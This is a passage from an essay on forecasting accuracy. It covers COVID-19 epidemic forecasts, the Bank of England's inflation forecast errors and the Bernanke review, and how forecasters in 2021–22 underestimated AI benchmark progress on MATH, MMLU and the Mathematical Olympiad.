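| People whose 75% range contained the number of deaths | 36% | 16% | 10% | |

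Only 36% of the experts' ranges contained the number of deaths, compared with the 75% expected from good calibration. Across all four questions (the fourth was about the worldwide death rate among infected people), good calibration would have produced ranges containing three of the answers on average, but the average expert's ranges contained 1.8 and the average layperson's contained 0.5.

Laypeople thought the virus was more than three times as deadly as it was, but expected it to infect a tiny fraction of the people it did. These errors partly cancelled out, so their forecasts of deaths were not much lower than the experts'. The experts had a good idea of how deadly the virus was, and their main mistake was about how far it would spread. Many of the UK's deaths came in a second wave that autumn.

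Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, so the panel was not an elite one. It included 65 statisticians and only 19 epidemiologists. That suits a study of the people journalists were phoning for opinions, but we can learn little from it about the scientists who advised the government.

*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews two later studies that compared people directly with models in forecasting COVID-19, one in Germany and Poland and one in the UK. In both, people tended to do better than the models on cases, but a combination of models did better than people on deaths. These results fit the explanation for the missed surges. A model can consistently use an early signal in recent data, but when the data contain no such signal, a person who has read about a new variant or a coming holiday may have information that the model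 lacks.

### Had forecasting failed?

In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters, a professional society, published opposing essays on whether COVID-19 forecasting had failed. In one, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued that it had, and that the errors had done great harm. An expanded version, *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2022), later appeared in the society's journal. Cripps and Tanner had also worked with Marchant on the study of IHME's ranges.

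Critics' best evidence against the forecasts was about hospitals. New York's governor had said the state might need 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care units. On 10 April, as intensive care numbers began to fall, the state had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital and 4,908 in intensive care. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of the state's reopening, but 896 people died. Models also disagreed about the near future. In early June, eight models on the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's website gave central forecasts ranging from 2,419 to 11,190 US deaths for a single week about three weeks away.

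Ioannidis and colleagues blamed the failures of COVID-19 forecasts on poor data, unrealistic assumptions about how people mix, undisclosed methods, groupthink and a tendency to publicise the most extreme results. They asked modellers to share code and data, state their uncertainty, and measure the harms of lockdowns as well as deaths from the virus. They thought some of the problems could not be fixed, because small errors in the inputs to a model of exponential growth can produce very large errors in its results.

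*(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, replied that IHME's model had many flaws and did not represent serious epidemic modelling. It also pointed out that the essay did not mention Ioannidis's mistaken April prediction of fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season. By mid-May the count was about 81,000. The post defended Imperial College London's models, describing their methods as open, though its author disclosed having worked with the lead modeller on one of them.

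Readers of the post noted that many early forecasts described what would happen if governments did nothing, and that governments then acted, partly because of the forecasts. They argued that surviving a drive with your seatbelt on doesn't show that the advice to wear it was bad. This argument defends the forecasts that assumed no government action, but not IHME's, which already assumed strict social distancing.

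Most of the essay's examples are forecasts that were too alarming, which is a weakness because IHME's errors ran both ways. IHME greatly overestimated the hospital beds needed in some states, but by April it was greatly underestimating deaths. The essay itself notes that IHME's forecasts of intensive care beds for New York and New Jersey ended up too low. Short-term forecasting also had some success, since the Hub's ensemble later beat the baseline on deaths by a wide margin. The essay's criticism holds up best for case forecasts and for forecasts made months ahead.

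The other essay was by Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, who objected to basing decisions on single-number forecasts, even ones that turn out right. Epidemic deaths are fat-tailed, with a few enormous disasters accounting for most of the total, so Taleb thought governments should prepare for the extreme outcome instead of the expected one. *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) contrasts this view with that of Ioannidis, who wanted better forecasts for policymakers.

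Taleb and Ioannidis disagreed partly about which past outbreaks to compare COVID-19 with. Taleb's evidence came from a study of 72 major epidemics. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that these were the most famous outbreaks, and that millions of small ones had gone unrecorded. Those small outbreaks would be very relevant to a newly discovered virus that had infected a dozen people. But by early June COVID-19 had killed about 410,000 people, so outbreaks that died out after a few cases were no longer comparable.

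### Scenarios, hospital admissions and influenza

The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, after its own checks found the forecast ranges unreliable during repeated surges. Few institutions that publish forecasts have dropped a type of forecast because it scored badly. Lopez and colleagues advised officials to use case forecasts only together with hospital and death data.

Modellers also separated forecasts, which predict what will happen, from scenario projections, which estimate what would happen under given conditions. The distinction had confused readers of IHME's work. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub opened in December 2020, as the first vaccines arrived, and looks 3 to 24 months ahead. As *Redefining pandemic preparedness* describes, its organisers usually vary two factors at a time, such as vaccination rates and the arrival of a new variant, and ask every team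 to model each combination.

A scenario projection can be wrong even if the modelling is right, because the scenario's assumptions may not hold. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) therefore assessed the assumptions and the projections separately. The assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant invalidated them. While they held, the ensemble's ranges contained about the right share of outcomes. The ensemble averaged the teams' probabilities instead of taking the median of their quantiles, so if two teams in ten were sure of a surge and eight ruled it out, it would still give the surge a 20% chance.

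The CDC also set up a standing Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics and Insight Net, a national network of academic, public and private groups. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* explains that health departments had little in-house modelling expertise in 2020 and had to improvise partnerships with universities. Modellers have since turned the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's format into free software, the hubverse, which any group can use to run a similar project. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* suggests that the Hub could have started earlier if this software had existed.

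Influenza has since been the clearest test of these methods. The CDC's FluSight project, which began before the pandemic, switched to forecasting hospital admissions for confirmed influenza in the 2021–22 season. Hospitals need to plan for admissions, which depend less on how many people get tested than case counts do. In the 2024–25 season, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, teams gave 23 quantiles for each of 53 places, one to three weeks ahead, and 38 models submitted enough forecasts to be scored.

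Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that 6 of 23 models beat a no-change baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The two seasons had different teams and different epidemics, so the rise is only weak evidence that modellers had improved. The ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second. Its forecast ranges were less reliable at longer horizons, and it still performed poorly when admissions were changing fast.

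## The inflation surge after the pandemic and the Bank of England's review

During the pandemic, economists were trying to forecast its effect on prices. As inflation rose in 2021, central banks mostly expected the rise to fade within a year or so. UK inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, the highest rate for four decades.

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set UK interest rates, aims to keep inflation at 2%. A change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect on prices, so the committee has to act on forecasts, which it publishes every quarter.

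### Forecasts of a short-lived rise

| Date of the Bank's forecast | Expected peak of UK inflation |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | 4.0%, at the end of 2021 |
| November 2021 | About 5%, in April 2022 |
| February 2022 | About 7.25%, in April 2022 |
| May 2022 | Just over 10%, at the end of 2022 |
| August 2022 | Just over 13%, at the end of 2022 |
| **Outcome** | **11.1%, in October 2022** |

Inflation exceeded each of the first four forecasts. The Bank made its largest error in August 2021, when it expected inflation to fall back to about 2.6% by the last quarter of 2022. Inflation averaged 10.8% in that quarter, 8.2 points above the forecast.

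Other central banks also underestimated inflation. In December 2021, policymakers at the US Federal Reserve expected US prices to rise by 2.6% over 2022, and staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) forecast average inflation of 3.2% in the euro area that year. The actual figures were nearly 6% in the US and 8.4% in the euro area.

### Bernanke's review

In July 2023 the Court, the Bank's board, asked Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, to review the Bank's forecasting. The Court wanted advice on forecasting in times of high uncertainty, and its terms of reference excluded judgement of the committee's past interest-rate decisions. Bernanke held about 60 interviews, spent three weeks at the Bank and sat in on the committee's rate-setting meeting.

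Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared the Bank with six other central banks, using the root mean squared error. This is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count heavily. For inflation one year ahead, in percentage points:

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Start of 2020 to early 2021 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
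|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| ECB | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Average of private UK forecasters | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |

Bernanke left the Federal Reserve out of this comparison because it publishes its forecasts on a different timetable, but its largest miss was also more than 4 points. He concluded that there was little reason to single out the Bank of England for criticism, and that large errors in those years were "probably inevitable".

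The Bank's forecast errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of private UK forecasters. By the formula for correlated errors, averaging the two sets of forecasts would have reduced the typical error by less than 1%. But a shock that nobody could foresee would produce the same result, so the correlation doesn't show whether the forecasters shared a fault or were only unlucky. Comparing the Bank with its peers can't settle this either, because, as Bernanke wrote, any deficiencies in method were characteristic of central banks in general.

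Bernanke was much harsher about the Bank's tools. Some of its software was out of date, and staff had to move results from one model to another by hand. Its central model, COMPASS, was a set of equations for how households, firms and the Bank respond to one another. The model had significant shortcomings, which staff compensated for with makeshift fixes and their own judgement. Producing the quarterly forecast left them little time to trace past errors or try out other assumptions.

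The committee also revised its forecasts slowly. Staff began each forecast from the previous one and adjusted it a little, which Bernanke thought could hide a change in how the economy worked. The forecast peak in inflation rose repeatedly from August 2021 to August 2022, which fits this description. A forecaster who uses all the available information should revise up about as often as down, because a predictable revision means the last forecast left something out. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 justified some of the upward revisions, however. When Bank staff later tested whether past revisions predicted new ones, the inflation forecasts narrowly passed and the growth and unemployment forecasts failed.

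Some forecast errors came from the committee's chosen assumptions, which were that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets and that the government would do only what it had already announced. In August 2022 the committee therefore assumed that households would get no further help with soaring energy bills, although almost everyone expected the government to step in. It did, and inflation peaked about 2 percentage points below the forecast.

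### How much nobody could have foreseen

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report*, published in January 2026, breaks down the 8.2-point miss. Wholesale gas prices rose by more than 600% over 2021 and 2022, and staff estimate that energy accounts for about 4 points. Other imported goods also became more expensive as supply chains were disrupted and demand recovered. This adds nearly 1 point under the Bank's usual rules for how import prices affect consumer prices. Staff attribute another 2 points to firms passing on these costs faster and more fully than those rules assume.

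Those last 2 points are a different kind of error, because the price rises may have been unforeseeable but the Bank's assumption about how firms would respond was part of its model. On these estimates, a forecaster who had known in August 2021 what would happen to energy and import prices would still have been about 3 points too low, or five times the typical forecast error before the pandemic. The energy estimate also favours the Bank, because it comes from a version of COMPASS that staff rebuilt after the surge.

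Energy prices explain even less of the errors in later forecasts. Forecasts made from August 2021 onwards were on average nearly 2 percentage points too low for inflation two years ahead, and nearly 3 points too low for wage growth. Energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. The likelier cause is that workers won higher pay to make up for higher prices, and firms then raised prices to cover the higher wages.

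The reference class mattered here because COMPASS was estimated on data from 1987 onwards, which leaves out the 1970s, when UK inflation passed 20%. In calm decades, people expect inflation to return to 2% whatever happens this year, and they don't build a price shock into their next pay claim. The Economics Observatory, a site where academics explain economic questions, argues that the Bank probably relied too much on these "anchored" expectations. Bernanke advised the Bank to stop assuming that expectations always stay anchored.

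The Bank defends its record by pointing out that simple statistical models would have done no better. Over 2015–25, their inflation forecasts would have been 10% to 20% less accurate than the Bank's one year ahead and about as accurate two or three years ahead. An earlier academic evaluation, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks. The Bank's evaluators take the comparison with statistical models as a sign that a more volatile economy caused most of the errors. But they trained those models on data starting in 1997, which included even less high inflation than the data used for COMPASS. The comparison shows that the Bank made good use of data from a calm period, but not whether it should have relied on that period.

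A forecaster who had relied on the 1970s, when inflation stayed high for years, would have made a different mistake by expecting the same after the pandemic. Inflation was back near 2% in 2024, within two years of its peak. In late 2023 the committee expected 3.3% for the third quarter of 2024, more than a percentage point too high.

Some economists thought Bernanke had been too gentle. *The Bernanke Review* (Aikman and Barwell, 2024) collected responses from people who follow the Bank closely, including Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics, who called the review "a huge missed opportunity" in the title of his essay. *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting* (Hendry and Muellbauer, 2024) welcomed Bernanke's report but described its language as "diplomatic" and identified further failings. The review's remit is part of the explanation, since the Court had not asked whether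 the committee raised interest rates too late. Bernanke's experience as a central banker also made the review well informed, but someone from outside the profession might have done more to question the assumptions that all central banks shared.

### What a fan chart claims

For about three decades the Bank published its forecasts as fan charts, in which bands spread out from the current inflation rate and grew wider and paler further into the future. The Bank claimed that the outcome would fall inside the fan 90% of the time. Staff set the fan's width from the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to 2020. The committee could then widen, narrow or tilt the fan to reflect its view of the risks.

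The basic test is to count how often outcomes fall outside the fans, as *The Economist*'s modellers did with their election ranges. If the fans are the right width, six or more of 20 independent outcomes will fall outside them only about once in 90 tries, so six misses would be good evidence that the fans were too narrow. But the Bank forecasts a year ahead every quarter, so its forecasts overlap, and one jump in gas prices can throw off four in a row. Five years of quarterly forecasts may therefore amount to only about five independent tests. Two or more misses in five would happen about 8% of the time even if the fans were the right width.

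A finer test looks at where each outcome fell within its fan. For every forecast, the reviewer calculates the probability that the fan gave to anything lower than the actual outcome. Over many forecasts, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. They bunch at both ends if the fans are too narrow, and at one end if the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The probabilities for 2022 would bunch near 1, a sign that the forecasts were too low.

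Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) tested the Bank's fan charts in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* and found them relatively well calibrated for inflation but less so for economic growth. A statistical method that uses current conditions to estimate risks did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

The Bank was therefore not usually overconfident, at least about inflation. But the width of its fan charts was based on the same calm past as its central forecast. If errors follow a bell curve, a fan based only on the typical error of 2015–19 would reach about 1.1 points either side of a one-year forecast. Including errors back to 2004 would widen it, but UK inflation never rose much above 5% between then and 2021, so no past error came near 8 points.

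Bernanke recommended scrapping the charts. He found that the committee's adjustments had little basis in data and gave a false sense of precision. He also found that newspapers rarely printed the charts. He proposed publishing the Bank's past forecast errors, a written description of the risks, and scenarios with different assumptions, such as much higher energy prices.

Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, disagreed in *Central reservations* (2026). He praised the fan chart for reminding people that a single forecast is fragile, and blamed its bad reputation on its inputs.

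### What the Bank changed

Lombardelli (2024) said in her first speech as deputy governor, *Managing the present, shaping the future*, that parts of the review made for "uncomfortable reading" and that the Bank had accepted all 12 recommendations. Two years later, the Bank had made progress on most of the main ones.

| Bernanke's advice | What the Bank had done by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Modernise data systems and software | Built a new system for checking forecasts and released its code; other upgrades continue |
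| Replace or overhaul COMPASS | Overhauled it, with a fuller treatment of energy, and began using the new version in February 2025 |
| Improve models of wages, prices and expectations | Adopted a new model of global export prices and a cross-check for wage effects; wages and unemployment remain weak spots |
| Trace the sources of errors | Published its first evaluation report and planned more |
| Use and publish scenarios | Described three "cases" in November 2024, then published scenarios with figures |
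| Give the central forecast less weight | Now presents it as a baseline that most members find reasonable, no longer as their "best collective judgement" |
| Drop fan charts | Moved away from them; Taylor discusses them as part of the "past framework" |

Bernanke left open whether the committee should publish its own forecast of interest rates. The committee still bases its central forecast on market rates, though it now also publishes simulations of how rates might respond in each scenario. Taylor thinks market rates are a poor guide and blames them in part for a run of errors from February 2025 to February 2026, when the committee kept revising its inflation forecasts down and unemployment forecasts up.

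In April 2026, when war with Iran had made energy prices very uncertain, the committee published three scenarios instead of a central forecast. In the mildest, inflation would peak at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year (Reuters, 2026). By September inflation was already 3.5%, and in November the Bank expected it to reach about 5% by mid-2027. We can't say whether the April report was a good forecast, because the committee offered none of the three paths as its best guess. If it had given the mildest path a 40% chance, for example, readers could now start to score the forecast.

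*Making scenarios add up* (2026), by Bank of England staff, notes that it is hard to judge how extreme a scenario is without a sense of the overall risks, and recommends using probability distributions alongside scenarios. A fan chart shows such a distribution, and although its numbers may have been unreliable, anyone could check them afterwards. The epidemic modellers who published scenarios later checked how long their assumptions had held, and the Bank could do the same for its own scenarios.

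### Early evidence from 2026

The forecasts that the Bank evaluated in January 2026 run only to August 2025, so they provide little evidence about the reforms. Run on its own over the past decade, the new version of COMPASS would have been as accurate as the Bank's published inflation forecasts one year ahead and slightly more accurate two and three years ahead, but staff redesigned it after they knew about the surge.

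The energy shock of 2026 is a better test. The Bank brought back its central forecast in July, and according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November, inflation in September was 0.4 percentage points above that forecast. Staff had expected petrol and diesel prices to ease, but they rose. The knock-on effects on other prices were smaller than forecast, whereas in 2022 they were larger. The Bank may have overcorrected after the last surge, or firms' fixed-price energy contracts may have delayed the effects.

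It is also too early to say whether decisions have improved. The committee raised interest rates from 3.75% to 4% in November 2026, when inflation was 3.5%. In the earlier surge, it didn't raise rates until December 2021, when inflation was above 5%. But the two decisions are hard to compare, because in 2021 rates were 0.1% and the economy was still recovering from lockdowns. The inflation forecast of about 5% for mid-2027 will be the first test of the overhauled models in a large energy shock.

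## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores made in 2021 and 2022

Few people who predicted the future of AI stated a number and a date that anyone could check. Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which AI systems are scored, made it possible to check forecasts. In 2021 and 2022, researchers ran two experiments in which forecasters gave probabilities for future benchmark scores. In both, AI systems improved at maths and language tasks much faster than most of the forecasters had expected.

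### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school maths competitions that the system has to answer without being given options. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. The other two tested computer vision.

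For each benchmark, 60 to 70 forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best published score as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, and Hypermind typically pays forecasters using a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts.

In 2021 the best system scored 6.9% on MATH, where a group of computer science students had scored between 40% and 90%. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and predicted that real progress would take new methods. On MMLU the best score was 44%, compared with 25% for guessing.

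| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, noted in 2023 that the forecasters had thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, and AI reached roughly that level three years early. By 2025 a model had scored 97.3% on a 500-question version of the test.

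The timing of one announcement made the first result look worse. Google published the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The best score before that was about 7% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). If Google had waited a day, the median forecast would have been about 6 points too high. But the forecast for June 2023 would still have been much too low, because the forecasters expected 21% and the best score by then was 69.6%.

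### Were the forecasters bad, or was progress surprising?

In his first review, in July 2022, Steinhardt considered reasons why the forecasts might have been poor. The prizes came to only about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, which would make ranges too narrow. The forecasters' experience was mostly in geopolitics.

To see how much these things mattered, he turned to other forecasts. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Their software didn't limit the width of their ranges, yet the 50.3% reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who had forecast the Hypermind questions and published his answers, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have included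 the result if the software had been better. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The software may therefore explain part of the MMLU miss, but not the MATH miss.

Experts would probably have done no better than the forecasters. In 2021, Steinhardt wrote that he found the forecasters' prediction of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high. He thought he expected faster progress than most machine learning researchers, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But none of these researchers had recorded a forecast, so the comparison relies on Steinhardt's impressions.

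In 2021, other language benchmarks were a better reference class for MATH than the few earlier attempts at MATH itself. Those attempts had all scored low, so it was natural to expect small gains, but scores on the other benchmarks had often jumped soon after publication. LAMBADA scores, for example, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A reader of Steinhardt's review suggested this comparison after the result was known, so hindsight may have influenced it, but the LAMBADA scores were public when the contest opened. They would have justified a much longer upper tail for MATH, even if the median had stayed low.

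Minerva also used methods that earlier attempts had lacked. It was trained further on technical writing, wrote out its reasoning step by step, and answered each question many times, with the most common answer taken as final. Choosing the most common answer added almost 17 points, while making the model about nine times larger added 7. A forecaster who considered only growth in model size would have missed most of the gain.

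### Steinhardt's own forecasts

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts. In July 2022 he and his research group spent an hour listing considerations, looking up data and revising their guesses. He published the reasoning along with the numbers in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), so that he could later check whether he had been right for the right reasons.

For MATH he approached the June 2023 score in several ways. The first was the trend. He put past progress at about 2.9 points a month, which would take the score from 50.3% to 85% in a year. Progress on other benchmarks usually slowed after a big jump, however, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace:

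50.3 + 0.6 × 12 × 2.9 = 71%.

He then added up the gains from specific improvements researchers might make, such as a better way of choosing among a model's answers (easily 8 points), more training data (about 5) and a better-trained base model (about 4). He didn't expect all of them to happen, and settled on a median gain of 21 points, which again gave 71%.

Finally, Steinhardt estimated the chance of no significant progress on MATH. Since the start of 2019, research groups had published six language models that set broad new records, or about 1.7 a year. If such releases arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For papers aimed specifically at maths, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which makes the chance of none 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of neither would be 6%. He raised this to 12% because a year without one would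 probably lack the other too, and because the makers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

He also raised his forecast a little, partly because he had been too low before and partly because forecasters on Metaculus expected 74%. His final median was 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

| | Steinhardt's median for June 2023 | Hypermind's median in July 2022 | Actual score |
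|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 82% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus forecast did slightly better than his. The MATH result was within the range Hypermind's forecasters gave, but the MMLU result was far outside their range for the second year running. Steinhardt had said publicly that their MMLU median was too low. Minerva did much better than the record-holder on the science and maths subjects, which make up a third of the exams, so a model combining the strengths of both would already have scored about 74%. Hypermind took forecasts for another month, but its final forecast was still much too low.

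In his second review, Steinhardt also compared the improvements he had listed as possible with what had happened. The new MATH record came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. He attributed roughly 5 points of the gain to the model's size, 4 to better use of computing power, 2 to more training data and 8 to training it on its own step-by-step solutions. He had expected most of these, but he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and he hadn't considered that a new system might be worse in some respect (GPT-4 saw less specialised maths text than Minerva). He advised forecasters to leave room for gains that no one has thought of, or that companies have made but not reported.

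This is one of the clearest cases in which a forecaster published a diagnosis, changed the method and then did better on an outcome that nobody outside the labs knew. But Steinhardt acknowledged that there were only two questions, and he made his forecasts just after a jump had shown how fast scores could rise.

### The 2022 tournament

The second, much larger experiment was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and answered shorter-term questions on the same subjects.

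Accounts differ on how many of those people were experts and how many were superforecasters. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalled 80 to 100 experts and about 100 superforecasters. The institute's written account gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, as reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). These figures add up to 169, so Karger was probably rounding from memory.

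The 89 experts specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields. At least 23 were AI specialists, since that many answered a survey after the tournament. Only five of them answered a question about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would arrive, and nine gave a date for a slightly different milestone. The benchmark forecasts of "domain experts" may also have come from a small group. The experts were not a random sample either, as about 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

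The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and finally each team saw what the others had predicted. They gave prizes for good written explanations as well as accurate forecasts, and collected more than five million words of writing. Some participants later complained that others had made little effort, and one recalled people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

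In 2025 the institute scored the first 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
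| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, the superforecasters' by more. They made these forecasts after Steinhardt's first review, which some participants had read. One team cited his results in an explanation that Steinhardt quotes, and took them "as a warning to not underestimate future progress".

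### Why the tournament's forecasts were too low

Participants' explanations support the idea that many superforecasters used the wrong reference class. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote afterwards that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments with AI. For most of the field's history, people who expected a breakthrough within a few years had been wrong. That record was a reasonable base rate for bold claims about AI in general, but a poor guide to next year's score on a language benchmark. In the team explanations that Hadshar summarises, some participants pointed to the rapid gains of recent years, and others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past and too little to the longer record. Those explanations were mostly about the arrival of advanced AI, so they are only indirect evidence about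 the benchmark forecasts.

The superforecasters' first answers on MATH are more direct evidence. At the start of the tournament, around the time Minerva reached 50%, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%. Steinhardt thought some of them might not have had time to look up the result, and that the experts may have done better because they knew about it. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, but if they had missed the news, their first answers still relied on general impressions of how slowly AI improves.

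Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend on training. Planned Obsolescence reports that both experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Stanford University's AI Index later estimated that Google had spent about $191 million on computing to train Gemini Ultra, which it announced in 2023. Talking to the superforecasters made the experts less accurate on this question, because they lowered forecasts that had started much higher. The superforecasters raised theirs a little.

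Underestimating spending explains some of the misses better than others. GPT-4's gain on MMLU came mainly from its scale, so a forecaster who expected flat budgets would have guessed much too low. The large gain on MATH in 2022 owed more to method, since a ninefold increase in model size added only 7 points.

A few people inside AI companies may also already know the answer to a question that everyone else is trying to forecast. One participant in both experiments commented on Steinhardt's second review that they had skipped the MMLU questions because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public.

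The forecasters' ranges were too narrow, which made their errors look worse. Steinhardt found that the AI experts in the tournament had almost the same median as he did for MATH in 2024 (80% against 80.7%), but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. He thought this was because most people new to forecasting underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be. Wider ranges would have raised the probability the groups gave to the actual results, but the forecasts would still have been too low on every benchmark.

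### The Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then. In mid-2022, after the Minerva result, the wider crowd on Metaculus had shortened its forecast of the time until an AI gold medal from about ten years to about seven.

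In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, were arguing about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden leaps. Christiano expected mostly smooth progress that people could extrapolate from existing trends, while Yudkowsky thought people could learn little from such trends about when a particular ability would appear. They looked for a question on which their views led to different forecasts, and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

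Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result does little to settle the argument. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, though Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had thought the two views equally plausible should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about two-thirds. Christiano had also put the chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem below 4%. In 2025 the systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and failed on the sixth, which is usually the hardest.

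The result distinguishes Yudkowsky and Christiano more clearly from the superforecasters than from each other. Yudkowsky's probability of gold was at least seven times the superforecasters' 2.3%, and Christiano's was close to the domain experts' 8.6%.

### Four questions or one

The tournament's four AI results look like strong evidence that experts forecast AI better than superforecasters do. If the four questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be

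superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 1 in 32,000
domain experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 1 in 500.

The outcomes would then be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. But all four questions depended on how quickly language models improved between 2022 and 2025. A forecaster who was too cautious about language models would do badly on all of them, just as forty polls of one election can share an error. On any one question, the experts' probability was only two to four times the superforecasters'. If the four questions amount to little more than one observation, the ratio is closer to 3 than to 65, and an outcome to which superforecasters gave about 10% does not count heavily against them.

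Writing full proofs at an Olympiad is a different skill from answering multiple-choice questions about a long text, and the superforecasters rated it about nine times less likely. Hypermind's forecasters, a separate group, also underestimated language models in both 2022 and 2023. They were close on video recognition and too optimistic about altered images, so they did not underestimate AI in general. It is fairly safe to say that generalist forecasters underestimated language models in these years. The evidence that experts are better in general is weaker, especially since the experts' figures may come from only a handful of AI specialists.

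### The other questions

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate of the superforecaster and expert groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

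Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and there the experts did worse:

| | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
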